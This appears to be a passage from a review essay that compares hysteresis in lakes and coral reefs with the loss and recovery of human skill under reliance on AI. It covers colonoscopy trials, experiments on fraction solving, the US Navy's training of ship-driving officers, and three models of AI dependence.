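Neither side has much evidence about recovery. Hillebrand and colleagues left out studies of efforts to relieve a pressure, so their 4,601 effects describe damage. Hysteresis concerns how a system responds when the pressure falls, and Capon's team found few records of that.

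### How many reefs look like Jamaica

The best-known coral reef case is far from typical. *Assessing evidence of phase shifts from coral to macroalgal dominance* (Bruno, Sweatman and colleagues, 2009) combined 3,581 surveys of 1,851 reefs from 1996 to 2006.

| Region | Reefs | Average coral cover | Average seaweed cover | Reefs with over 25% seaweed | Reefs with over 50% seaweed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
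| Caribbean | 530 | 20% | 24% | 39% | 10% |
| Florida Keys | 160 | 8% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Indo-Pacific | 963 | 33% | 12% | 13% | 1% |
| Great Barrier Reef | 198 | 31% | 9% | 10% | 1% |

Only 25 of the reefs had changed about as severely as Jamaica's, and all but one of those were in the Caribbean. Reefs that lost coral did not usually gain much seaweed. Nearly two-thirds of the 379 reefs with no more than 10% coral had no more than 20% seaweed. Sponges and sea fans may have taken over some of the space. Bruno and colleagues note that most reefs lay between coral and seaweed dominance, which they consider hard to reconcile with two stable states.

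The surveys mostly recorded the condition of each reef, not its history. They began after the Caribbean's worst losses and ended before the severe heatwaves of 2016 and 2023. How common a degraded state is also doesn't show how hard it is to reverse. Few reefs in the Indo-Pacific have much seaweed, but at Moorea, neighbouring reefs with the same fish stayed in different states for three years.

That experiment is a small-scale counterexample to the claim by Dudgeon, Aronson and colleagues (2010), in *Phase shifts and stable states*, that degraded reefs should return to coral to the extent that people restore the environment. Mumby (2009) thought field experiments could hardly settle the matter, largely because manipulating reefs on a large scale raises ethical problems. The Moorea reefs were only a few square metres each.

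The reef surveys also show that full recovery is hard to define. Ten remote Pacific reefs with little or no fishing averaged 13% seaweed, ranging from 3% to 28%. Caribbean reefs in the late 1970s and early 1980s had about 7%, but the huge numbers of urchins then may have kept seaweed unnaturally low. A manager who uses the 1970s as the target could class a healthy reef as unrecovered.

### Abrupt, stuck and irreversible are separate properties

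Krueger and colleagues compare eleven cases from physics, ecology and society, including magnets, epidemics, lakes and segregated neighbourhoods. Many have thresholds, but abruptness, hysteresis, irreversibility and predictability do not usually occur together. Water freezes abruptly, for example, but ice melts again when it reabsorbs the heat.

In American cities, researchers looked for the share of black residents at which white residents would leave a neighbourhood. Early studies found no universal figure. Later ones found that the threshold differed between cities and was associated with racial attitudes, which changed over time. Although the basic mechanism, in which each departure encourages the next, was common across cities, a threshold found in one could not be applied to another. Lake managers have the same difficulty with critical nutrient loads, which differ between lakes.

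Warning signs also don't transfer reliably between lakes. In five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, researchers often detected signs beforehand, sometimes years ahead, but the indicators agreed poorly with one another. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* examines nine long lake records and concludes that many accepted regime shifts were not critical transitions, the abrupt jumps between alternative states that such signals are supposed to precede. It is therefore hard to tell from an abrupt change whether a lake will be difficult to restore, or from a slow recovery whether it crossed a threshold.

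### Why the famous cases mislead

Ecologists became interested in two-state lakes because some lakes stayed murky after expensive cuts in nutrients. Lakes that cleared on schedule posed no such puzzle, and if fewer of them are studied, hysteresis can look more common than it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that towns cut the nutrients in 1,000 lakes and that 50 of them, or 5%, have hysteresis. If researchers publish studies of all 50 but only a tenth of the rest, about a third of the 145 lakes in the literature will have hysteresis.

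Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy*, distinguish between collecting cases that support a theory and asking what proportion of all relevant cases do. They argue that ecology has done too much collecting of supporting cases, partly because journals prefer a clear example to a study of a theory's limits. They also think researchers demand more of results that cast doubt on a theory than of results that support it. Hillebrand and two of Lade's colleagues at the Stockholm Resilience Centre are co-authors.

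Short records add another bias, because they can make recovery look impossible or damage look slight. In the 35 lakes that Jeppesen's team compared, phosphorus took 10 to 15 years to stabilize, so a five-year study would make most of them look as if they were not recovering. At Konza, a study of the same length would have missed the spread of shrubs after the fires stopped.

Selection can also make recovery look easier than it is, as in the survey by Hilt's team, which mostly left out lakes that stayed murky. A town can't work out its own lake's odds of recovery from the famous failures or from lists of successes. Only a survey of every lake whose nutrient load was cut, whatever happened next, could provide an estimate.

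### Telling a lag from hysteresis

A lag can produce the same loop as hysteresis on a graph of a lake's condition against its load. Suppose a lake has only one state but its condition runs ten years behind its load, which rises and later falls by 0.1 grams per square metre each year. The lake's condition reflects a load 1 gram lower than the present one while the load is rising, and 1 gram higher while it is falling. The load therefore has to be 2 grams lower during recovery than it was during decline for the lake to reach the same condition, which looks exactly like overshoot.

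If the load had changed half as fast, the gap would have been 1 gram. As the pressure changes more slowly, a gap caused by a lag shrinks towards zero, while one caused by hysteresis shrinks only to the distance between the two thresholds. Comparing similar lakes whose loads fell at different speeds could help separate the two explanations, as could a single record in which the pressure rises and falls several times. According to *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, an accurate test of hysteresis in Lake Sanabria, in Spain, would need a longer record of this kind, with some back-and-forth between wet and dry years.

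Few managers have such records, but they can compare sites that began in different states and are now under the same pressure. If the difference between the sites is narrowing, that suggests a lag, even if they are still far apart. If the difference holds steady for longer than the slowest part of the system takes to respond, the system is more likely to have two stable states. In a lake, the slowest part may be the phosphorus in the mud, the fish or the plants, each of which can take 10 to 15 years to respond. Cedar Creek's fertilised plots had gone longer than that without recovering when researchers last surveyed them, though a very long lag is still possible there.

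Removing fish from a lake can also help show whether it has two stable states. If the water then stays clear for decades at an unchanged nutrient load, a lag can't explain it. A relapse is harder to interpret, because the lake may have only one stable state or its load may be too high for the clear one.

### Advice that holds either way

Both accounts support cutting the nutrient load. If algae simply follow nutrients, every reduction brings some improvement after a lag. If there are two thresholds, a cut that stops short of the lower one may have no visible effect, but it reduces the push needed to restore clear water and makes a later relapse less likely. Managers should therefore expect to wait at least 10 to 15 years before calling a cut a failure, and should track plants, mud and fish as well as algae.

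Polluting up to an estimated threshold is risky. Lade and colleagues argue for a margin of safety because the position of a threshold is uncertain. They cite experiments in which people harvesting a shared resource avoided a threshold once they knew it existed. Hillebrand and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. They found large responses, some more than fivefold, even at the smallest pressures in their data.

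The lake survey is not enough to support the advice to rely on nutrient cuts alone, because Davidson and colleagues compared lakes by their nutrients, not by whether people had removed the fish. Removing fish may give a town several clear summers even if the effect wears off, and plants that return in that time may leave seeds in the mud. The town should cut nutrients first and budget for repeating the fish removal.

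A manager who removes the fish after a long, steady cut in nutrients doesn't need to know beforehand which account is right. If the water stays clear after the fish return, one removal was enough. If it turns murky again within ten years, the nutrient load is probably still too high under either account, and the next round of spending should go towards lowering it.

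## Studies of people who rely on AI: whether lost ability returns

To learn whether a skill returns, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before they start using it, while they rely on it, and after they stop. People might go through that cycle in months, whereas Lake Veluwe took decades, but hardly any studies have followed people through all of it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, lists when each study measured its outcomes, including "End of session" and "End of task". Studies like these can detect a loss, but they end before anyone could recover.

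### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The strongest sign of lost ability among working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that can mark suspicious spots on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

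*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients differed between the two periods, the team did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. The first and third objections are weaker than they sound. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall only just missed significance. The missing viewing times matter more, because doctors find fewer adenomas when they spend less time looking.

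The comparison ended while the doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, so nobody measured recovery. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI support for diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

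| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The doctors' unaided skill may have fallen and recovered, or it may never have fallen. The team can't tell which, because it never tested them without AI during the middle phase, when they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss could fade once doctors stop using AI. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't be checked with either study's data.

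In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the earlier odds, after adjustment for patients' age and sex. In the Norwegian trial, the corresponding figure was 0.93 for experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 for inexperienced doctors (0.79 to 1.34). Although the two studies counted different growths, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one would fit the data.

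There are other reasons for caution. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations after the AI phase.

AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and found that those who trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who trained conventionally. With only six people, differences in talent could explain much of the gap.

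### Pilots, and a year away from the microscope

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite simulator research in which 38 to 44% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning that they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. They add that pilots kept their manual skills well. That is uncertain, since the title of one of the two studies they cite for it states that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Pilots probably lose some of both kinds of skill, and they may lose more of their thinking skills because the autopilot takes those over more completely.

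Park and colleagues describe tests of pilots who had flown with automation for years, but by their account nobody retested the pilots after a period of manual flying. Heavier users of satellite navigation showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, and they weren't retested after a period without it either.

The closest measurement of relearning comes from surgical training rather than AI use. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports on beginners who were retested a year after learning to stitch under a microscope. They had slowed down, but one repeat attempt brought them back to their old speed, with a median gain of about six minutes. The quality of their work also improved but stayed significantly below its level at the end of training, so measuring speed alone would have suggested a full recovery.

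### Minutes after the AI disappears

Experiments on generative AI can randomly assign who uses AI, which the colonoscopy studies did not do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some alone. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and skipped almost twice as many.

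Part of that gap was an artefact of how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak solvers with AI could reach three by asking it for answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group at 71% and the others at 77%. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

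How people used the AI seems to matter more than whether they had it.

| Use of AI in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| *Worked alone (comparison group)* | | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may reflect existing differences between them, although the groups had scored about the same beforehand.

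These results do not show the kind of skill loss that matters for AI dependence, because people do not forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who asked the AI for answers had missed the practice, and they may have been less willing to make an effort for a small flat fee. Liu and colleagues tested them within minutes of removing the AI, so it is unknown whether they were back to normal the next day.

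Other short experiments also suggest that the way people use AI affects how well they do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once help was removed. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on people's use of an AI assistant led them to rely on it for fewer answers. Their unaided scores were close to, but no higher than, those of people who had never had AI.

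Some experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people answered follow-up questions about a task right after losing access to AI. Those who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and less educated users did slightly better. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI improved from 30.6% to 56.3% on a test, and access to AI added another 7.2 points. The researchers retested them a week later, which is rare, and found a smaller advantage. But these students were learning something new, so the experiment could not show whether people regain a skill they once had.

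### Months with AI, and two weeks without it

There is less evidence over longer periods, and most of it concerns schools. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework marks rose, but their closed-book exam marks fell and they also did worse in entrance exams. They were not randomly assigned to use AI. The paper also summarises a study by Rani and colleagues, which tested people on new questions just after they had used AI. Their accuracy declined over several weeks, but the study had no comparison group without AI. As summarised there, neither study followed people after they had stopped using AI.

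Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after access returned. During the block, some asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The group's working hours did not change significantly.

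The researchers did not test anyone's ability, so the experiment does not show whether lost ability returned. The closest measure is how competent people felt, which can differ from how competent they were. The two-week group felt more competent than the other group at the later follow-up, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not at the end of the two weeks. To join, people also had to accept 40 dollars a week to go without AI, which would put off anyone who could not do their job without it, the people whose recovery matters most here.

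With so little data, the claim that AI dependence has hysteresis currently rests on models. Three from 2026 reach that result by different routes.

### A trap made of choices

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) simulates a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone gives a benefit equal to the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Working with AI gives a fixed benefit, *b*, regardless of skill. Skill rises towards 1 in people who work alone and decays towards 0 in people who use AI. From time to time, each person looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's way of working, with a higher chance if the peer gets a larger benefit. The pressure in this model is the benefit of AI, which could come from better or cheaper tools, and the response is the spread of AI use.

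The flip threshold is *b* = 1. In a population of experts, everyone earns 1, so the first AI user attracts imitators only if *b* is above 1.

Returning to unaided work is harder than giving it up. In the model, if everyone uses AI and one person stops, that person starts with almost no skill and improves with practice, but may go back to AI at any moment. The population returns to unaided work only if this person's skill, averaged over the time spent without AI, is worth more than AI. Lambiotte gives an example in which people reconsider about once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks. If people copied one another almost at random, the person would go back to AI at a rate of 0.5 a week and relearn at a rate of 0.2, so the average skill would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29 of an expert's. The exact figure is 0.32, because copying favours higher earners and the least skilled therefore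 go back to AI first. People therefore abandon AI only when it is worth less than a third of an expert's skill, although it has to be as good as an expert before it takes over.

If people relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises to 0.49. The speed at which skills erode doesn't affect this threshold, because everyone has already lost their skills by then. Before that point, faster erosion makes a population easier to tip. With *b* at 0.6, between the two thresholds, AI use takes over once it passes 71% of the population if skills erode slowly, but 48% if they erode four times as fast.

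Those tipping points assume that skills have had time to adjust. If they haven't, the outcome also depends on who has the skill. For example, with *b* again at 0.6, a population of 100 might have 70 AI users and 60 experts. If all 30 non-users and 30 of the AI users are experts, everyone goes back to working without AI. If only 12 non-users and 48 AI users are experts, everyone ends up using AI. At this starting point, a unit of skill counts about 2.9 times as much in a non-user as in an AI user, because imitators see what non-users earn, while AI users' skill decays unseen. The ratio is higher when skills erode faster.

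Hysteresis weakens when people sometimes try the other way of working at random, regardless of what their peers do. If they do so in 2% of their decisions, the two thresholds move from 1 and 0.32 to 0.82 and 0.48, and the overshoot falls from 68% to about 41%. Hysteresis also weakens when AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce much the same thing, and when AI works better for skilled users. In one set of simulations, the range of *b* with two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 once 40% of a user's skill counted towards the value of AI-assisted work.

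The speed at which *b* changes affects the size of the loop an observer would see, as the speed of change does in lakes. When *b* rose and fell slowly, AI use crossed the halfway mark at 0.86 on the way up and 0.45 on the way down. When *b* changed about thirty times faster, the crossings were at 1.11 and 0.19, so a researcher who took the wider loop at face value would greatly overestimate the overshoot. A temporary rise in *b* can also keep people using AI after it ends. When *b* jumped from 0.6 to 1.2 and back, the population recovered after a 15-week boost but stayed with AI after a 17-week one, on the same weekly time scale.

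In Lambiotte's model, people never lose the ability to relearn. If AI disappeared for everyone, average skill would rise from zero to 63% of its maximum in five weeks and to 95% in fifteen. People stay dependent because those who stop using AI earn too little, for too long, to persuade others to stop. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so its thresholds are only illustrative.

### A trap made of weak skills

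In Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, the difficulty lies in the rebuilding itself. The model describes what a worker, team or firm can do when its problems change. This adaptive capacity, *z*, runs from 0 to 1, and with the paper's illustrative parameters it follows

dz/dt = 4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

Here *s* is exploratory activity, such as diagnosing a fault or trying out alternatives without help. It is 0.85 with no AI and drops to 0.25 at full AI use. The first term is rebuilding and the second is decay. Because rebuilding depends on the square of *z*, a team with very little capacity gains almost nothing from practice. Battu's reason for this is that practice works better where there are mentors, routines and some prior competence to build on.

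Capacity can stay high until AI use passes about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that, it drifts towards zero, and cutting AI use later restores it only if enough is left. Solving the equation for different cutbacks gives the minimum capacity that must remain for recovery.

| AI use after the cutback | Capacity needed to recover without help | Level to which it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.95 |
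| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Above 0.58 | No recovery | None |

If AI use stops altogether, the team is stuck only if it has already lost more than 95% of its capacity. Suppose that a wholly unused capacity halves every year. A team starting from the healthy level of 0.95 would then have to rely fully on AI for a little over seven years to fall below the threshold of 0.046. A team that had sunk to 0.10 would recover unaided once it gave up AI, but it would need about eight years to get back to 0.90. An observer would probably mistake this slow recovery for failure.

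The lock-in looks more realistic when a team only partly cuts back its AI use. A team that goes from full use to half and stays there is stuck if its capacity is below 0.29, much as a lake can stay murky after a partial cut in nutrients.

All of this depends on the exponent of 2 in the rebuilding term. Battu states that the exponent must exceed 1 for the trap to exist. With an exponent of 1, any remaining capacity would eventually regrow once AI use returned to zero. I doubt that the exponent exceeds 1 for a single person relearning a practised skill, given how quickly the microsurgery trainees recovered their speed. An exponent above 1 is more plausible for an organisation, which can lose the people who would have taught the others.

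The loss would also be easy to miss. In the model, a team with little capacity still does familiar work well and struggles only when the work changes. Fraction problems and routine colonoscopies are familiar work, so they are a poor test of this loss. The effect reverses if the AI makes people explore more, for example by asking for their diagnosis before giving its own.

### The "enrichment paradox"

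Park and colleagues track human capability, *H*, and delegation, *D*, the share of work that people hand to AI:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the model's first equation, people learn from the work they keep at a rate set by α, faster if they already know something, and forget the work they hand over at a rate set by β. In the second, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people and when other people delegate too. The AI's capability, *K*, is its score divided by a human expert's.

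The paper's main result is a threshold near *K* = 0.85. In simulations of 100 people, average capability stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80, then drops to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. In the underlying equations, full capability remains stable until *K* reaches 1. The simulated collapse comes earlier because chance events push individuals out of that stable state. With other parameter values, the threshold falls between 0.82 and 0.92. By the paper's measure, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so researchers could look for the predicted collapse now.

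The paper also recommends that people do 20% of their tasks without AI. Its introduction states that this would "preserve the majority of human capability", but its simulations support a weaker claim. At *K* = 0.9, capability is 0.159 with no rule and 0.305 with the 20% rule. This is a 92% improvement from a very low base, and it is still well below 0.5, the level that the paper treats as resilient. Only the 40% rule exceeds that level, at 0.528.

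The strongest-looking evidence is the model's fit to school mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But the fit uses only the capability equation, with internet adoption standing in for delegation. That equation does not include *K*, so the fit cannot be used to test the 0.85 threshold, and the data contain no practice rule to evaluate. Internet adoption also rose throughout the period, so there was no period of reduced use in which ability could have recovered. A separate straight line for each country fits the scores more closely, and the model ranks first only after a penalty for extra parameters. Park and colleagues accept that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

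The paper's claim that dependence is practically irreversible needs to be split in two. In its equation, capability always returns if people stop delegating completely. Starting from nothing, it reaches one half after about 4.6/α, roughly a twentieth of the paper's stated timescale of 100/α. That could still be a long time. The school-score fit puts α at 0.013, which would mean about 350 years if the unit is a year, but that rate describes how national averages drift, so it is a poor guide to how fast a person relearns.

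The trap comes from the delegation equation. Once everyone delegates and nobody has any skill, social pressure alone keeps them delegating, even to an AI with no capability. No drop in AI quality would then make people stop, which is hard to believe of anyone whose work depended on that quality.

### Data that could tell the models apart

The three models differ on whether people recover lost ability when they stop using AI. In Lambiotte's model, and in Park and colleagues' model if delegation really stops, everyone relearns. Hysteresis in both comes from people's reluctance to stop. In Battu's model, people who have lost almost all their ability can fail to recover even if they stop completely.

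A trial like the Norwegian one could begin to separate these possibilities if doctors also did some examinations without AI during the AI phase. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 unaided examinations in each phase, before allowing for differences between doctors. This is feasible, since the Norwegian trial had more than 1,000 examinations in each phase for its experienced group. If unaided detection fell and then recovered without retraining, a loss of that size would have been reversible. Several more tests after AI ended would show how long recovery took.

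Testing for Battu's threshold is harder, because people would have to lose much more ability. The paper proposes bringing groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes, some through a long period of heavy use, and then testing them on unfamiliar problems. If only current use matters, the groups should perform alike. If their histories also matter, some groups, chosen at random, should receive retraining. It would be good evidence of two stable states if the loss persisted without retraining but a single course repaired it lastingly, just as it is when a lake stays clear after one fish removal. Slow relearning could look the same for a while, so the researchers would have to keep testing the groups that had no retraining until their scores stopped rising.

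If Lambiotte's trap exists, use of an AI tool should stay high after a temporary price cut that lasted beyond some critical time, and fall back after a shorter one. Companies that sell AI tools may have the records to check this, but they would also need to know how well their customers work without the tool, because habit or the nuisance of changing software could keep use high without any loss of skill.

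## What the restoration record suggests about restoring human control

Ecologists have tried to reverse the damage in dozens of lakes, reefs and grasslands, but hardly anyone has followed a group of people into dependence on AI and out again. How much we can learn from the ecological record depends on how well the parts of an ecosystem match the parts of an organisation that relies on AI.

| In an ecosystem | With AI | How well they match |
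|---|---|---|
| Nutrient load | Reliance on AI | Fairly well, but reliance is partly a choice and has no agreed unit |
| Living plants | Experts who still work unaided | Closely |
| Seeds in the lake bed | Training routes, manuals and manual procedures | Fairly well, though a training route disappears once nobody runs it |
| Phosphorus stored in the mud | Contracts and software built around AI | Partly |
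| Phosphorus stored in the mud | Lost records | Poorly |
| Warming seas | Competition between firms or states | Fairly well, though laws and treaties could limit competition |

Lake plants keep the water clear enough for other plants to grow. Experts do something similar when they train newcomers, notice the AI's mistakes and show colleagues that people can still do the work by hand. If too few plants or experts remain, new ones struggle to get established.

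A long contract can keep reliance on AI high after a manager has decided to cut it, much as phosphorus stored in a lake's mud goes on feeding algae after a sewage works opens. But the manager can look up when the contract ends, or pay to leave early. Lost records are more like a lake bed without seeds, because they stay missing until someone writes them again, whereas stored phosphorus eventually runs down.

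Reliance on AI has no unit of measurement, so nobody can tell a hospital to cut its AI use by 40% the way a lake manager can aim for a phosphorus level. The ecological record can suggest which measures to combine and in what order, but not how large each one should be.

Dependence on AI is also not clearly a degraded state. Most people prefer a clear lake, but a firm that depends on AI may do better work than it did before. In Lambiotte's model, once AI is worth more than an expert's work, imitation alone will never bring a population back to unaided work. People may still want to be able to check the AI, correct it and manage without it for a while. Airlines already have this narrower aim. The autopilot does most of the flying, but pilots are supposed to stay able to take over.

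### Attempts to keep or regain a manual skill

The best-measured attempt to restore a lost skill concerns driving warships, where the cause was cheaper training, not AI. In 2003 the US Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers, taught in classrooms and simulators, with software they used aboard their first ship, saving about $50 million a year. *Navy Readiness* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that classroom and simulator teaching returned from late 2010. In 2017 two collisions killed 17 sailors, and the Navy's reviews listed poor training and inexperience among the contributing factors. Early in 2018, inspectors tested 164 officers who had recently qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. They found significant problems in 29 of them and some concerns in another 108.

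Classroom teaching had been back for seven years by then, so the skill seems not to have returned with the training. But the later entry course lasted nine weeks, so the Navy had not restored its earlier level of training, let alone exceeded it. Because the Navy developed the test only after the collisions, there are also no scores from before 2003 to compare.

The Navy then planned to increase ship-driving training in an officer's first years from 174 hours to 535, at a cost of more than $467 million through 2025. Eighteen students with no time at sea took a pilot version of a new four-week course, and some outperformed qualified officers with more than a year at sea on a test. The course and the test both relied partly on simulators, which may have favoured the students.

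Cunha and Salazar's *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (2020) analysed tests of 66 officers in 2019. The scores were almost identical to those of 2018, but these officers had probably started their first tours before the new course existed. Half had about 200 hours or less of bridge experience, and most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days. Officers with more hours did not score better, although those who knew more did. The sample was small, but the results give little reason to expect that more time at sea would have restored the skill without teaching.

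Commanders noticed a difference in officers who had taken the newer training, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021), though one of the commanders quoted was by then running the school. GAO reports that by 2022 the Navy was testing more than 1,500 officers a year, and that it has since compared the results with logbooks of the officers' experience. Navy officials had warned that it might take 16 years or more to find out whether the changes produced better commanding officers.

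The Navy's return to navigating by the stars was much smaller. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in 2006 and brought it back in 2015 (Arneson, *Charting a New Course*, 2015). Officers worried that an enemy could jam satellite navigation. When an instructor asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars, one student half-heartedly raised her hand and another wavered (Michigan Public, *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*, 2016).

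The Navy could quickly restart teaching celestial navigation because it still had sextants, a textbook and people who knew the method. But the required classroom instruction lasted only three hours, though nearly 600 students got further practice on summer cruises. The Coast Guard requires its largest ships to stay proficient in the method. Even so, a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute complained that most sextants got more attention during annual inventories than from officers on watch. The Navy is teaching the method again, but it is much less clear whether its officers have regained the skill.

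Airlines have tried to maintain pilots' manual flying skills, which pilots rarely use. After several accidents, including the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, oversees manual flying. Its report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), includes an FAA estimate that automation is used for 90% of flight time. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited actively discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

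The FAA issued a safety alert on manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The FAA's 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*, covers manual flying, monitoring and automated systems. Its draft suggested more opportunities to fly by hand. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported that the FAA was still citing persistent "vulnerabilities of flight crew automation management", nine years after the 2013 alert. Airlines need not follow the practices the circular recommends. This is weak evidence about pilots' skills, but it suggests that advice alone changes airlines slowly.

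Schools are the newest case. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students. It is too early to judge the results. The younger children are mostly learning skills for the first time, so the bans are more like keeping nutrients out of a clear lake than restoring a murky one. Schools also can't easily stop children from using AI at home.

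### Seven lessons, from weak to strong

Going back to an earlier level of AI use may not restore what people could do before. Cutting nutrients back to an earlier level was not enough to restore Lake Veluwe or Cedar Creek's heavily fertilised plots, though the survey of 902 shallow lakes gives no reason to think this is the usual outcome. For AI, the only support comes from uncalibrated models, and the Navy never went back to its earlier level of training, so its case doesn't test the claim. Confidence that the claim holds for any particular organisation should be low, but it would still be unwise to assume that ability has recovered without testing it.

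Recovery may also come in patches. In Lake Veluwe, stoneworts cleared the shallows years before the rest of the lake turned clear. Something similar happened in the Navy's Littoral Combat Ships, small warships whose rotating crews learned to drive mostly ashore, in sophisticated simulators. By the Navy's account, these officers often outperformed others, and it based the new fleet-wide training on their programme. This is only one case, and the Navy was judging its own programme. Lambiotte's model can't be used to test the idea, because everyone in it mixes freely. Confidence in this pattern is low, but starting with the teams that have kept the skill has little downside.

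Reversing a shift is probably easier and less expensive if it starts early. When researchers stopped fertilising an experimental lake at the first warning signs, the algae soon declined. In Lambiotte's model, a temporary advantage for AI locks people into depending on it after about 16 weeks. That falls to 11 weeks if skills erode four times as fast, and rises to about 37 if they erode a quarter as fast. The Navy's saving of $50 million a year would have come to about $350 million over seven years, less than it later planned to spend on training, although that spending also covered new simulator centres.

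It is hard to tell when it is still early. At Konza, grass cover held steady for eight years after the fires stopped, then dropped sharply. A team that has lost skill may likewise look fine until its work changes. There is moderate support for acting early, but almost none for any particular deadline.

A lasting cut in AI use and a one-off effort to rebuild skills should work better together than either does alone. Lake Wolderwijd cleared after managers had flushed it for years and then removed its fish. Similarly, in Battu's model, the further a team cuts its AI use, the less retraining it needs before it can recover the rest of its skills by itself.

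Battu lists four ways to rebuild: apprenticeship, protected practice, retraining and having people diagnose a problem before they see the AI's answer. The Navy also combined measures, adding to its new courses a plan to put new officers on ships that would be in operation for 15 of the officers' first 18 months. Confidence is moderate because the models and the lake evidence both support combining measures, but nobody has tried this on AI dependence.

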